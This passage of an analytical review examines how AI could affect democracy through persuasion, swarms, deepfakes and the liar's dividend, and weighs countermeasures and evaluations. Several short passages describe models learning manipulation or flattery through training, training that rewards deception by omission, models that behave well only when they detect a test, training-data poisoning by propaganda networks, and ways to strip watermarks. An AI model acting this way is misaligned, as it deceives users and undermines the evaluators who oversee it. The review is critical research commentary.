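| Persistence | 15% of the effect lasts: 600 | 50% of the effect lasts: 100,000 |
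| Share of all voters | 0.006% | 1% |

The 15% figure is roughly the share of the AI's effect that remained after several months in the experiment with champion debaters. The 50% figure is based on the untested assumption that regular conversations sustain the effect.

The AI is equally persuasive in both cases, but the second outcome is about 167 times larger. Reach and attention account for a fiftyfold difference, and persistence accounts for the rest. Making the AI twice as persuasive would only double either result, so the size of the effect depends much more on who already has an audience than on how persuasive the AI is.

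The calculation is crude. The total could be larger if people who change their minds persuade their friends, and smaller if the other side runs its own campaign or if people who accept an invitation to discuss a policy already support it.

### Reasons to expect small effects

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

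Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to estimate the cost of getting people's attention. Their first experiment compared a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a three-minute video of a teacher. Each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. The researchers then used three paid methods to recruit people for chatbot conversations and compared the costs with those of YouTube advertising.

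| Method | Cost of one conversation or view | Estimated cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisements | $0.05 | $100 |

For the chatbot, Chen and colleagues assumed that 5 in 100 people would stay persuaded, so they divided the cost of a conversation by 0.05. For YouTube, they assumed that an advertisement keeps only 1% of the effect it has in a survey. It would then persuade one viewer in 2,000, at a cost of $100. (Simon gives the range for chatbots as $48 to $75.)

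The comparison depends almost entirely on the 1% figure. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would persist in real life and used the lowest answer. The median answer was 14%, which would make advertising cost about $7 per persuaded voter. They also assumed that chatbots keep their whole effect outside the experiment, which they acknowledge may favor chatbots. The study therefore doesn't establish that chatbots are cheaper. In the study, a "persuaded voter" is someone who changed their mind about a policy, not necessarily about how to vote.

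The recruitment figures are more informative. The AI accounted for only about 5 cents of the $3.68, so a free model would hardly have made the campaign cheaper. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that, at that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes.

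Newer models may be more persuasive once they have someone's attention. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. However, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares more recent models with such advertisements and concludes that AI can be "a powerful alternative". Greater persuasiveness would lower the cost per voter, but it would not make it easier to start the conversation.

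Manipulators may be limited by something other than their ability to make content. Bengio cites research suggesting that "cheapfakes", made with simple methods such as cutting a clip or giving it a false caption, may do as much harm as deepfakes. If a real video with the wrong date misleads people as well as a deepfake does, better AI would add little to the harm.

Voters also hear many competing messages. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments and found that contact from campaigns had minimal persuasive effects in American general elections. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes a similar view, held by Guess, Nyhan and Reifler among others, that false stories are a small part of what people read and that any single message has little influence among so many others.

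People may also be harder to persuade when a mistake would harm them, as with a decision about their pension. This is more reassuring about financial decisions than about politics, because one vote almost never decides an election and a voter loses little by being wrong. Bengio cites studies in which people could tell true information from false but often lacked an incentive to do so, particularly on social media.

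### Reasons to expect large effects

The Meta advertisements show how hard it is to bring people to a chatbot, but more than a billion people now use one every week, according to the UN Panel. A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't need advertisements to reach people. It could slant the chatbot's answers on purpose, or by accident through its training methods. Chen and colleagues themselves expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots.

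Sceptics can reply that many conversations have nothing to do with politics, and that a company caught slanting its answers would lose customers. This deterrent is weaker for small biases, which no individual user could detect.

Outsiders may also be able to reach the chatbots' audience. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes "LLM grooming", in which propagandists fill the web with false articles so that AI companies will collect them as training data. The paper cites the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies the same articles across hundreds of domains. Its sites are awkward to use and attract few human visitors, which suggests it publishes mainly for the programs that gather text for AI models. This is good evidence that someone is trying to influence chatbots, but it doesn't show how far the chatbots' answers have changed or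 whether any users believed them.

Training is another reason to expect larger effects. Models rewarded for answers that users like learn to flatter, and they could learn more effective kinds of manipulation in the same way. If a model sometimes makes users feel guilty for disagreeing, and such answers earn better ratings, training will make them more common even though nobody asked for them. Bengio also mentions some evidence that AI systems can use tactics that people are especially vulnerable to, because people developed their defences against other humans. Developers can train against manipulation they recognise, so this argument applies mainly to tactics that neither they nor their users notice.

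Chen and colleagues tested only single conversations, but they consider it very likely that chatbots will become more persuasive with repeated use, as users come to trust and grow attached to them. The sceptics' best answer is that regular users also see more of a chatbot's mistakes, which can make them doubt it.

Finally, propagandists sometimes get distribution for free, because readers share their stories. In an experiment that Bengio describes, people rated AI-generated fake news as about 20% less accurate than fake news by human writers, but they were willing to share both at a rate of about 12%. A false story can therefore spread through people who aren't sure they believe it. But since the sharing rate was about the same for both, AI gives propagandists no particular advantage here.

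### AI swarms

The UN Panel bases several of its claims about AI and democracy on a 2026 *Science* paper by Schroeder and colleagues. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision, and can operate on several platforms.

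The agents in a swarm might map a social network to find a community likely to be receptive, such as a local parents' group. They would join it under invented identities and spend weeks chatting about ordinary subjects in the group's slang. Then they would try out many versions of a political message and spread the one that gets the best response through other accounts. The operator would pay for computing but not for advertising, so the swarm would avoid the main cost in Chen and colleagues' estimate.

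Schroeder and colleagues also discuss an apparent counterexample, the covert operation that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016. Researchers found that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and they detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues respond that the operation depended on human staff, who are expensive, work limited hours and can test only a few messages. It may also have aimed to spread distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout could miss.

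A swarm of AI agents could post more and learn faster, but that doesn't explain why more people would pay attention. A thousand fake parents would still compete for the same limited time that real parents spend online. A swarm could plausibly be better at passing for ordinary users. Older detection systems look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, and agents with different writing styles and schedules might escape them. Platforms may also be reluctant to search hard for fake accounts, which can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. But a platform loses that revenue if real people leave, so Schroeder and colleagues expect companies to step in before that happens.

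The paper calls its predictions "conditional claims that may materialize", especially where platforms reward engagement over authenticity. It also mentions opposing trends, such as people moving to smaller communities and relying more on news outlets they can verify.

The UN Panel leaves out most of these conditions when it writes that agents can enable influence operations "at unprecedented scale and precision". Its next sentence closely resembles one in Schroeder and colleagues' paper but cites a 2019 law review article on deepfakes and Schiff and colleagues' experiments on politicians' excuses, neither of which is about swarms. The Panel cites the paper elsewhere, on synthetic consensus. Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, is one of the paper's 22 authors, so the two documents do not independently support each other.

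No one has shown that such swarms are common. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, an October 2026 paper about Africa, finds that components such as memory, planning and consistent personas are emerging, but that fully autonomous swarms are "not yet proven to be widely deployed". It distinguishes swarms from operations in which people use AI to run many accounts. Most of the campaigns that AI companies have exposed fit the latter description.

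### Harms that don't require persuasion

Even if AI content rarely changes anyone's mind about an issue, it could change what people think others believe or whether they trust evidence. The UN Panel names three such harms: synthetic consensus, epistemic erosion and the liar's dividend.

Synthetic consensus works because people treat the number of voices as evidence, which is often sensible. If 100 people independently estimate a quantity and each is typically wrong by 10 units, their average will typically be wrong by only about 1, because independent errors tend to cancel. If one operator writes all 100 estimates, their average is no better than a single guess but looks as convincing as the average of 100 independent ones. A swarm could exploit this by making support for a proposal seem to come from many unconnected groups.

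AI could be used to manipulate politicians as well as voters. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to over 7,000 American state legislators. AI had written half of the emails and students the other half, but all claimed to be from constituents. *AI and Democracy’s Digital Identity Crisis* (2023) reports that the AI emails got only 2% fewer replies. A lobbyist with today's far better models could therefore fake widespread public support without persuading any voters. But the experiment didn't test whether the emails changed legislators' votes. It only measured replies, which office staff may send to almost anyone.

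Epistemic erosion, in which people lose their shared ability to tell truth from falsehood, would happen more slowly. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) describes one way it could happen. Recordings have served as an "epistemic backstop" for the news because a video could settle a dispute about what someone did. If anyone can fake a convincing video, a real one no longer settles the dispute. The UN Panel's reference for epistemic erosion is a 2019 law review article by Chesney and Citron. The article predates ChatGPT, so the Panel's claim rests on an argument about what might happen rather than a measured decline.

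### Experiments on the liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is easier to test, because a researcher can show people real evidence and vary the politician's excuse. Schiff and colleagues did this in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals and then saw an invented response from the politician. In some versions, the politician called the story fake and argued that nobody can know what is true any more. In others, the politician tried to rally supporters by blaming opponents.

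Both kinds of false claim, when used against written reports, raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did, and across party lines. They mostly failed against video, although blaming opponents helped in one of the two video experiments. General trust in the media didn't consistently fall.

The false claims of fake news were "at least as effective" as a simple denial. Some of the benefit may therefore come from denying the scandal at all, which politicians did long before deepfakes. To show that AI adds to this benefit, a study would have to find that blaming a deepfake works clearly better than a simple denial.

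*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reported a stronger result with video. In the study, 182 people in Germany saw a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false statement rated the politician's leadership ability 1.1 to 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the clip.

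This contradicts Schiff and colleagues less than it first appears to. A politician who apologises admits the offence, so the damage done by apologising may explain part of the difference. In their video experiments, Schiff and colleagues compared the false claims with giving no response, a condition that Grohmann and colleagues didn't include. Participants' belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points). Most participants were students, and none could vote for these politicians or had reason to know their records.

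In a more encouraging case from Sudan, described in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a public figure named Ardol claimed on Twitter that authentic footage was AI-generated, arguing that anyone's voice is now easy to imitate. Most commenters rejected the claim because they thought AI could not yet produce the inside jokes and local jargon in the footage. That was a reasonable inference, but it will protect people less as AI gets better at producing both.

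The two studies suggest that a modest liar's dividend is likely for written reports and possible for video. They provide little support for rapid epistemic erosion, since neither team found that a false claim lowered general trust in the media. But they tested only a single exposure, so they can't rule out a gradual decline. Grohmann and colleagues found that people more inclined to see the real video as fake trusted the media less (a correlation of −0.20), but the distrust may have come first.

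### Whether societies will adapt

Bengio also describes a more optimistic possibility, in which people adjust their shared rules for deciding what to believe, as they did after image-editing software became common. Most people no longer treat a striking photograph from an unknown source as proof, and instead ask who published it and whether anyone else has confirmed it. The same habits could work for AI-generated video.

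Schroeder and colleagues describe less welcome ways people might adapt. If people can't tell which accounts are human, they may trust only celebrities, verified accounts and big brands, which would make it harder for ordinary people to be heard. Others may retreat into private groups, which can be safer and more pleasant but expose them to fewer opposing views. Photo editing is also an imperfect precedent, because it took some skill and a doctored photograph couldn't respond to the people who saw it.

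Adaptation and erosion can look identical if researchers measure only how many people fall for fakes. In this invented example, fewer people believe false reports in both outcomes:

| | Believe a true report | Believe a false report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| After useful adaptation | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| After epistemic erosion | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

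A campaign that only warns people about deepfakes could lead to useful adaptation, in which people get better at telling true reports from false ones, or to epistemic erosion, in which they become more suspicious of all reports. Epistemic erosion would benefit a politician with a real scandal, because people would be more likely to doubt true reports about it.

### Observations that would count against each view

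The sceptics have good evidence about outsiders who have to find an audience through advertisements or fake accounts, but much less about chatbots that people already consult every day. Their view would be hard to defend if a popular chatbot's answers on some issue shifted after an update and its users' opinions then moved the same way by several points and stayed there for months, while the opinions of similar people who used other chatbots didn't move. That would show that the difficulty of getting people's attention no longer protects the public.

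People who expect large effects should become less confident if chatbot use keeps growing and studies of this kind keep finding almost no effect. On epistemic erosion, the optimists would have the better case if the gap between people's belief in true reports and their belief in false ones held steady or widened over several years in which AI content became much more common.

The swarm theory is harder to test because an undetected swarm leaves the same public record as no swarm. Its supporters therefore need to specify what an independent audit should find. The theory would be much less plausible if auditors with full access to several platforms' records checked a large random sample of politically active accounts during an election and found hardly any autonomous agents, or found many that real users ignored.

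## Tests of countermeasures and checks before release

Governments and companies can try to reduce manipulation before they know how large its effects could become. They can help people recognise AI-made content, change how models behave, or test models before release. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence for all proposed countermeasures as mixed.

### Warnings and labels

Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which warnings doubled the share of people who identified an AI-made video, from 10.7% to 21.6%. Nearly four in five people who were warned still failed to identify it.

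The study's design makes the result look even weaker. The researchers warned participants only that at least one of the five videos they watched was a deepfake. An answer was correct if the participant picked the deepfake and no other video. Someone who chose one video at random would have been right 20% of the time, so the warning may mainly have convinced people to pick something. Among people who watched videos without any warning, 32.9% of those who saw a deepfake noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only genuine videos.

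CESS, a social science centre at Nuffield College, Oxford, worked on the study and concludes that such warnings don't enable people to find the irregularities themselves by looking closer. A useful warning therefore has to identify the fake, and viewers have to trust whoever identified it.

Clark and Lewandowsky report in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* that deepfakes can still influence viewers who have received a warning.

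*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest test of labels on written arguments. Participants read messages about policies that were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human, or unlabeled. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it. The study could have missed a small effect.

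This result isn't necessarily a failure of judgement, because an argument about housing policy is equally good whether a person or an AI wrote it. A video, by contrast, is evidence only if it shows something that happened, so a viewer who knows it is fake should ignore it. Clark and Lewandowsky's finding is therefore more worrying than the one about written arguments.

Other studies have found that labels do affect how people judge messages. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) reviews two examples. In one experiment, people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another, people disliked vaccine messages more when they thought an AI had written them than when they thought a health authority had.

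Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the researchers measured. People may rate an AI author lower and still take its advice. In a third study in the review, participants rated an AI source as less competent but were just as willing to use or share what it wrote.

The evidence against labels is also slightly weaker than it appears in the Safety Report 2026, because one of the three studies that Bengio and colleagues cite tested warnings that a message was targeted at the reader, not labels about AI.

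Labels have another weakness that these experiments can't measure. Propagandists won't voluntarily label their AI content, and if honest companies label theirs, people may come to assume that anything without a label is genuine.

### Detectors and watermarks

If propagandists don't label their fake media, others have to detect it. Developers train detection software on collections of real and fake media, then use similar collections, called benchmarks, to measure how well it works. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, detectors did about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the usual benchmarks. The benchmarks were out of date, and a detector that has learned to spot the flaws of older image generators may not find those flaws in images from newer ones.

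False alarms are a problem even for a good detector, because most videos are genuine. Suppose 1 in 100 videos is a deepfake, and a detector catches 90% of deepfakes but wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos. Out of 10,000 videos, it flags 90 deepfakes and 495 genuine ones. If it catches only half as many deepfakes outside the laboratory, it flags 45 deepfakes and the same 495 genuine videos. Then 11 of every 12 flags are wrong, and a politician could cite a wrong flag to dismiss a real recording.

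A watermark makes detection easier because the developer plants the evidence in advance. It is a signal that people don't notice but software can find. In images, it can consist of tiny changes to the pixels. A simple watermark for text works like this:

1. Before the model writes each word, a secret key splits its vocabulary at random into two halves, one of them "favoured".
2. Where several words would do, the model leans towards the favoured ones. It might write "large" instead of "big".
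3. Anyone who has the key can recreate the splits and count the favoured words in a text.

A writer who doesn't know the key will use favoured words about half the time, or about 100 times in 200 words. The chance that such a writer would use at least 140 is less than one in ten million. In a 40-word comment, the same share is 28 favoured words, which this writer would reach or exceed by chance about once in 120 comments. Watermarks therefore work much better for long articles than for the short posts that many influence operations produce.

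Watermarks are also easy to damage. If someone replaces half the words in the 200-word text, the count falls to about 120, a level that about 1 in 350 human-written texts would reach. Bengio and colleagues warn that skilled people can remove watermarks or deceive the detectors, especially with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer may be able to turn the watermark off.

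The reverse approach is to mark genuine content. A camera could attach a digital signature to each recording, which would let a news organisation confirm where the file came from. This would help people who need to prove that a recording is genuine, so they have good reason to cooperate. However, a witness with an old phone would have no signature to offer, and a wrongdoer could use its absence to cast doubt on the recording.

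Companies could also log everything their models produce and compare suspicious content with the log, but they would have to store an enormous amount of material, including private conversations. Bengio and colleagues think that combining these methods could make up for the limits of each.

None of them shows whether the content is true or manipulative. A watermark would appear in both a chatbot's accurate medical advice and a fabricated scandal. It would also do little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, who is harmed even if every viewer knows the image is fake.

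### Teaching people about AI

Education could in principle protect people against manipulation that no detector would catch. According to the OECD's *Facts not Fakes* (2024), a review of how governments respond to disinformation, Estonia has a high-school course called "Media and Manipulation".

Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence that AI literacy reduces manipulation. They add that people who know a lot about AI, or use it often, are just as likely to be deceived. But the study they cite for this is a Turing test, in which people chat with a human and a machine and try to tell which is which, so it doesn't measure whether they fall for bad arguments. Another paper they cite on education reports that digital literacy lessons can help people spot deepfakes.

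The UN Panel calls current literacy programmes necessary but not sufficient. It finds that most teach people how to operate the technology but neglect the critical knowledge needed to use it safely, that few have had a rigorous independent evaluation, and that schools and employers have been slow to adopt them. It also insists that literacy should complement, not replace, the responsibilities of developers and regulators. This concern is reasonable, because a company that sells a manipulative product would prefer government-funded literacy lessons to responsibilities of its own.

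A good evaluation would also check that pupils still believe true reports, because otherwise a course that only made them more suspicious could look like a success.

### Training models to be truthful

Changing the models would protect people who never take a course. Developers could reward a model for true statements and penalise it for false ones, but they would have to decide which statements are true. That is easy for the melting point of steel and much harder for the likely effects of a tax. Developers could restrict this training to settled facts, but most political arguments depend on claims that aren't settled.

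Bengio and colleagues also warn that such training can backfire by rewarding deception that is harder to detect. Suppose a model sometimes invents statistics and sometimes leaves out important facts, and the people checking its answers catch 80% of the inventions but 10% of the omissions. If every misleading answer they catch receives the same penalty, training discourages invented statistics eight times as strongly as omissions. The model might then invent almost nothing but still mislead people by omission, and its developer would measure a large improvement in honesty.

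Some researchers would instead train models to support users' autonomy or wellbeing. That avoids having to define truth, but developers then have to decide what is good for the user, who may disagree.

Companies can also monitor what a released model writes and intervene when it becomes manipulative. They would need a working definition of manipulation and access to the conversations. They don't have that access when somebody runs a downloaded model privately.

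### The Shanghai test

Developers can also test how manipulative a model is before releasing it. Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often have the model try to persuade another AI. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models this way at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute.

They define persuasion and manipulation together, as causing significant shifts in the opinions of people or models through dialogue, "especially" by unfair or hidden influence and "often" against the target's interests, so the definition requires neither unfairness nor harm. They then treat a significant shift as a sign of "successful persuasion and manipulation". As in most persuasion experiments, an excellent argument would therefore score the same as a trick that shifted opinions equally.

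In the main test, each model tried to reverse the attitude of the same AI "voter". Liu and colleagues counted any shift in the intended direction, however small, as a success. A second test measured how often each model could manipulate the voter's vote.

| Model | Average shift | Success in changing attitudes | Success in manipulating votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.87 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
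| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.21 | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.97 | 97.1% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.25 | 95.5% | 87.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 3.37 | 95.3% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4 | 3.62 | 92.2% | 79.2% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 4.37 | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.96 | 89.0% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.69 | 82.6% | 65.3% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 3.64 | 82.2% | 94.4% |

The 98.8% success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 means that the AI voter shifted at least slightly in nearly every conversation, not that the model could persuade 98.8% of people. The experiments with human participants measured how much more people shifted than they would have after a neutral chat, but success in this test didn't require a larger shift than that.

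A high score may also depend more on the voter than on the persuader. Liu and colleagues think that language models give way easily because developers train them to please users, and a test of their own countermeasure supports this. They retrained two small models on 9,566 records of human behaviour to make them resist persuasion. Against the same eight persuaders, the average shift then fell by 62% for one model and 49% for the other, so the drop came from the change in the targets. (The 62% should probably be about 60%, because the eight results for that model before retraining average 3.33, not the 3.56 in the table.)

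This countermeasure could be valuable for AI agents that negotiate or buy things on someone's behalf, since other agents will try to talk them into bad deals. It does not directly protect people, because it leaves the persuasive models as persuasive as before.

The most worrying models also differ between the two tests. Doubao had the lowest success rate at changing attitudes and the highest at manipulating votes. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two success rates is only about 0.1, so a developer could make a model look safer by choosing which test to use.

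This kind of test is still useful for comparing versions of the same model. It is cheap enough to repeat after every update, and a sudden jump in scores would be a good reason to pay for a trial with people. An earlier experiment by the laboratory, which used human participants and covered nine controversial topics, found that more capable models were generally more persuasive. In the vote test, however, the 36-billion-parameter Seed model did better than GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

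### Turning a score into a limit

In a safety framework, a developer describes how it will manage the risks of more capable models, ideally with thresholds at which it must add safeguards or hold a model back. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

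The Shanghai framework lists persuasion and manipulation alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks, but it is much harder to set a threshold for persuasion.

In a cybersecurity test, the model either breaks into the system or doesn't. The UN Panel describes a test with 1,507 tasks, each requiring an AI agent to reproduce a known flaw in real software. The best models succeeded 83.1% of the time in 2026, up from 22.6% a year earlier. Developers responded to such results by giving only selected organisations access to the strongest models. For biological weapons, companies added safeguards when they couldn't rule out that a model would give novices meaningful help. Both decisions were based on tasks that few legitimate users need a public chatbot to perform.

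Persuasion has no such dividing line. If a model that moves opinions by 9 points is safe, one that moves them by 12 isn't obviously dangerous, and the same skill makes a model good at explaining why a patient should take a medicine. Test results also depend on how people use the model. In the *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models moved opinions by 8.3 points with basic instructions and by 10.6 points when told to use information. With a limit of 10 points, the same models would pass or fail depending on a sentence or two of instructions that any customer could write.

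The number of people a model reaches matters at least as much as how persuasive it is, and a laboratory test can't measure how many people it will reach. The UN Panel argues that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, setting and users, instead of the model alone. This would be better, but a company can't fully test how people use a product before it has users.

A low score on a persuasion test may not be reassuring, because the model may have refused to try rather than been unpersuasive, and users can sometimes get around a refusal. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a model might behave well only when it detects a test.

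The EU's AI Act ties its ban on manipulation to significant harm, so regulators don't have to measure persuasiveness. Harm is the right target, but regulators would have to show that it is at least likely, and the evidence is weakest on harm.

Limiting how often a model manipulates people without being asked to would be more practical. In the Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini used at least one manipulative tactic in 8.8% of its replies when it had no instructions to manipulate. Hardly any legitimate user would miss those tactics, so a developer could be required to reduce that rate without making the model worse at honest explanation. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a manipulative tactic, but could do so from a transcript.

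### From content to systems

The UN Panel says the most urgent shift required in governance is "from content moderation to system architecture". Content moderation means judging individual posts or answers and removing the bad ones. Rules on system architecture would cover how a product targets people, what it amplifies and what its developer trained it to maximise.

Companion apps are the best argument for this approach. A companion app can make someone dependent without sending a single false or offensive message, so a moderator could approve every line of the conversation. A rule against training the app to prolong conversations would address the cause. The same applies to sycophancy, which arises in training and affects millions of private chats that no moderator will read.

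The case is weaker for a fabricated recording two days before an election. Changing a platform's design might slow the recording's spread, but somebody also has to decide quickly whether to take it down. Rules about systems can also require judgements about content. For example, a government that orders a platform to stop amplifying "polarising" posts has to say which posts those are.

The Panel's claim that rules about outputs alone will "consistently fall behind" is a plausible prediction, but the Panel has little evidence that rules about systems work better. It acknowledges that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of governance instruments "remains thin", and that the more than 40 types in use rarely include measurement of their effects.

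The Panel's main evidence about what governments do now is an OECD review of 23 countries. According to the Panel, the review found that strategies against disinformation were the exception. In the next sentence, the Panel states without a reference that most frameworks haven't incorporated insights from persuasion science. Fourteen pages later, it cites the review again and attributes that claim to the OECD as well.

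The OECD survey is an unlikely source for that claim, because it covered how governments organise their work, such as whether they had a strategy or a coordinating body. It also included 24 countries, not 23. Its data are from 2023, before most of the experiments on AI persuasion, so governments could hardly have used those results.

The claim about strategies is accurate but incomplete. Only nine of the 24 countries had a national strategy specifically on disinformation. Another seven covered it in broader documents, such as Germany's national security strategy, for a total of 16. 54% of the countries had a body to coordinate the work across government.

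The Panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and a statement about the most urgent shift "required" in governance seems not to comply. The Panel could have made nearly the same point within its mandate by writing that rules about content alone will miss harms caused by targeting and amplification. Governments could then have weighed that against cost and freedom of expression. By stating what is required, the Panel makes that choice for them. Bengio and colleagues, who also avoid recommendations, list difficulties that policymakers face and leave the choice open.

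### Who decides what is false

The most serious objection to measures against disinformation is that they give somebody the power to decide what others may say or read. Governments have an interest in calling their critics' claims false. Even an honest official can be wrong, and a correct claim may look like misinformation until there is evidence for it. The OECD warns that action against disinformation "must not lead to greater information control".

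Private companies don't solve the problem. If a developer trains a chatbot to avoid "false" political claims, a few employees' judgements shape the answers millions of people get, and those people can't vote the employees out. CESS notes that viewers may dismiss warnings on deepfakes as politically motivated or biased. Even an accurate warning is then least likely to work on the people who most distrust its issuer.

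One reply is that a government can answer a falsehood without suppressing it. Under the Dutch strategy, as the OECD describes it, labelling disinformation and checking facts are not primarily the government's job, but the state may debunk false information when national security, public health, or social or economic stability is at stake. Debunking leaves the original claim available, so citizens can compare it with the government's response. But these exceptions cover many of the subjects on which people most distrust official statements, as they did during the pandemic.

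Some governments, including France and Sweden, limit their agencies to foreign interference. Others, such as Latvia, set legal limits on what a coordinating body may do. Both approaches reduce the risk that officials will police domestic opponents. A focus on foreign operations is harder to maintain when AI lets a foreign operator write like a local, because an agency may have to investigate citizens' posts to find out who wrote them.

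Governments can also avoid many disputes about truth by regulating conduct. A rule against cloning a candidate's voice without permission, or against running a thousand fake accounts, applies whether or not the message is true. Such rules are the best response to covert campaigns, because an operator who poses as a thousand voters is deceiving people about who is speaking. The rules still need exceptions for satire and for people with good reason to stay anonymous.

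This answer is less complete for chatbots. A chatbot has no opinions of its own to suppress, but its users have a right to seek and receive information, and some want help writing a one-sided speech or want to hear the best case for an unpopular view. A rule that made chatbots avoid persuasion would restrict those users too. Requiring a company to disclose what it has instructed or trained its chatbot to promote would restrict them much less, and nobody would have to decide whether the chatbot's claims were true.
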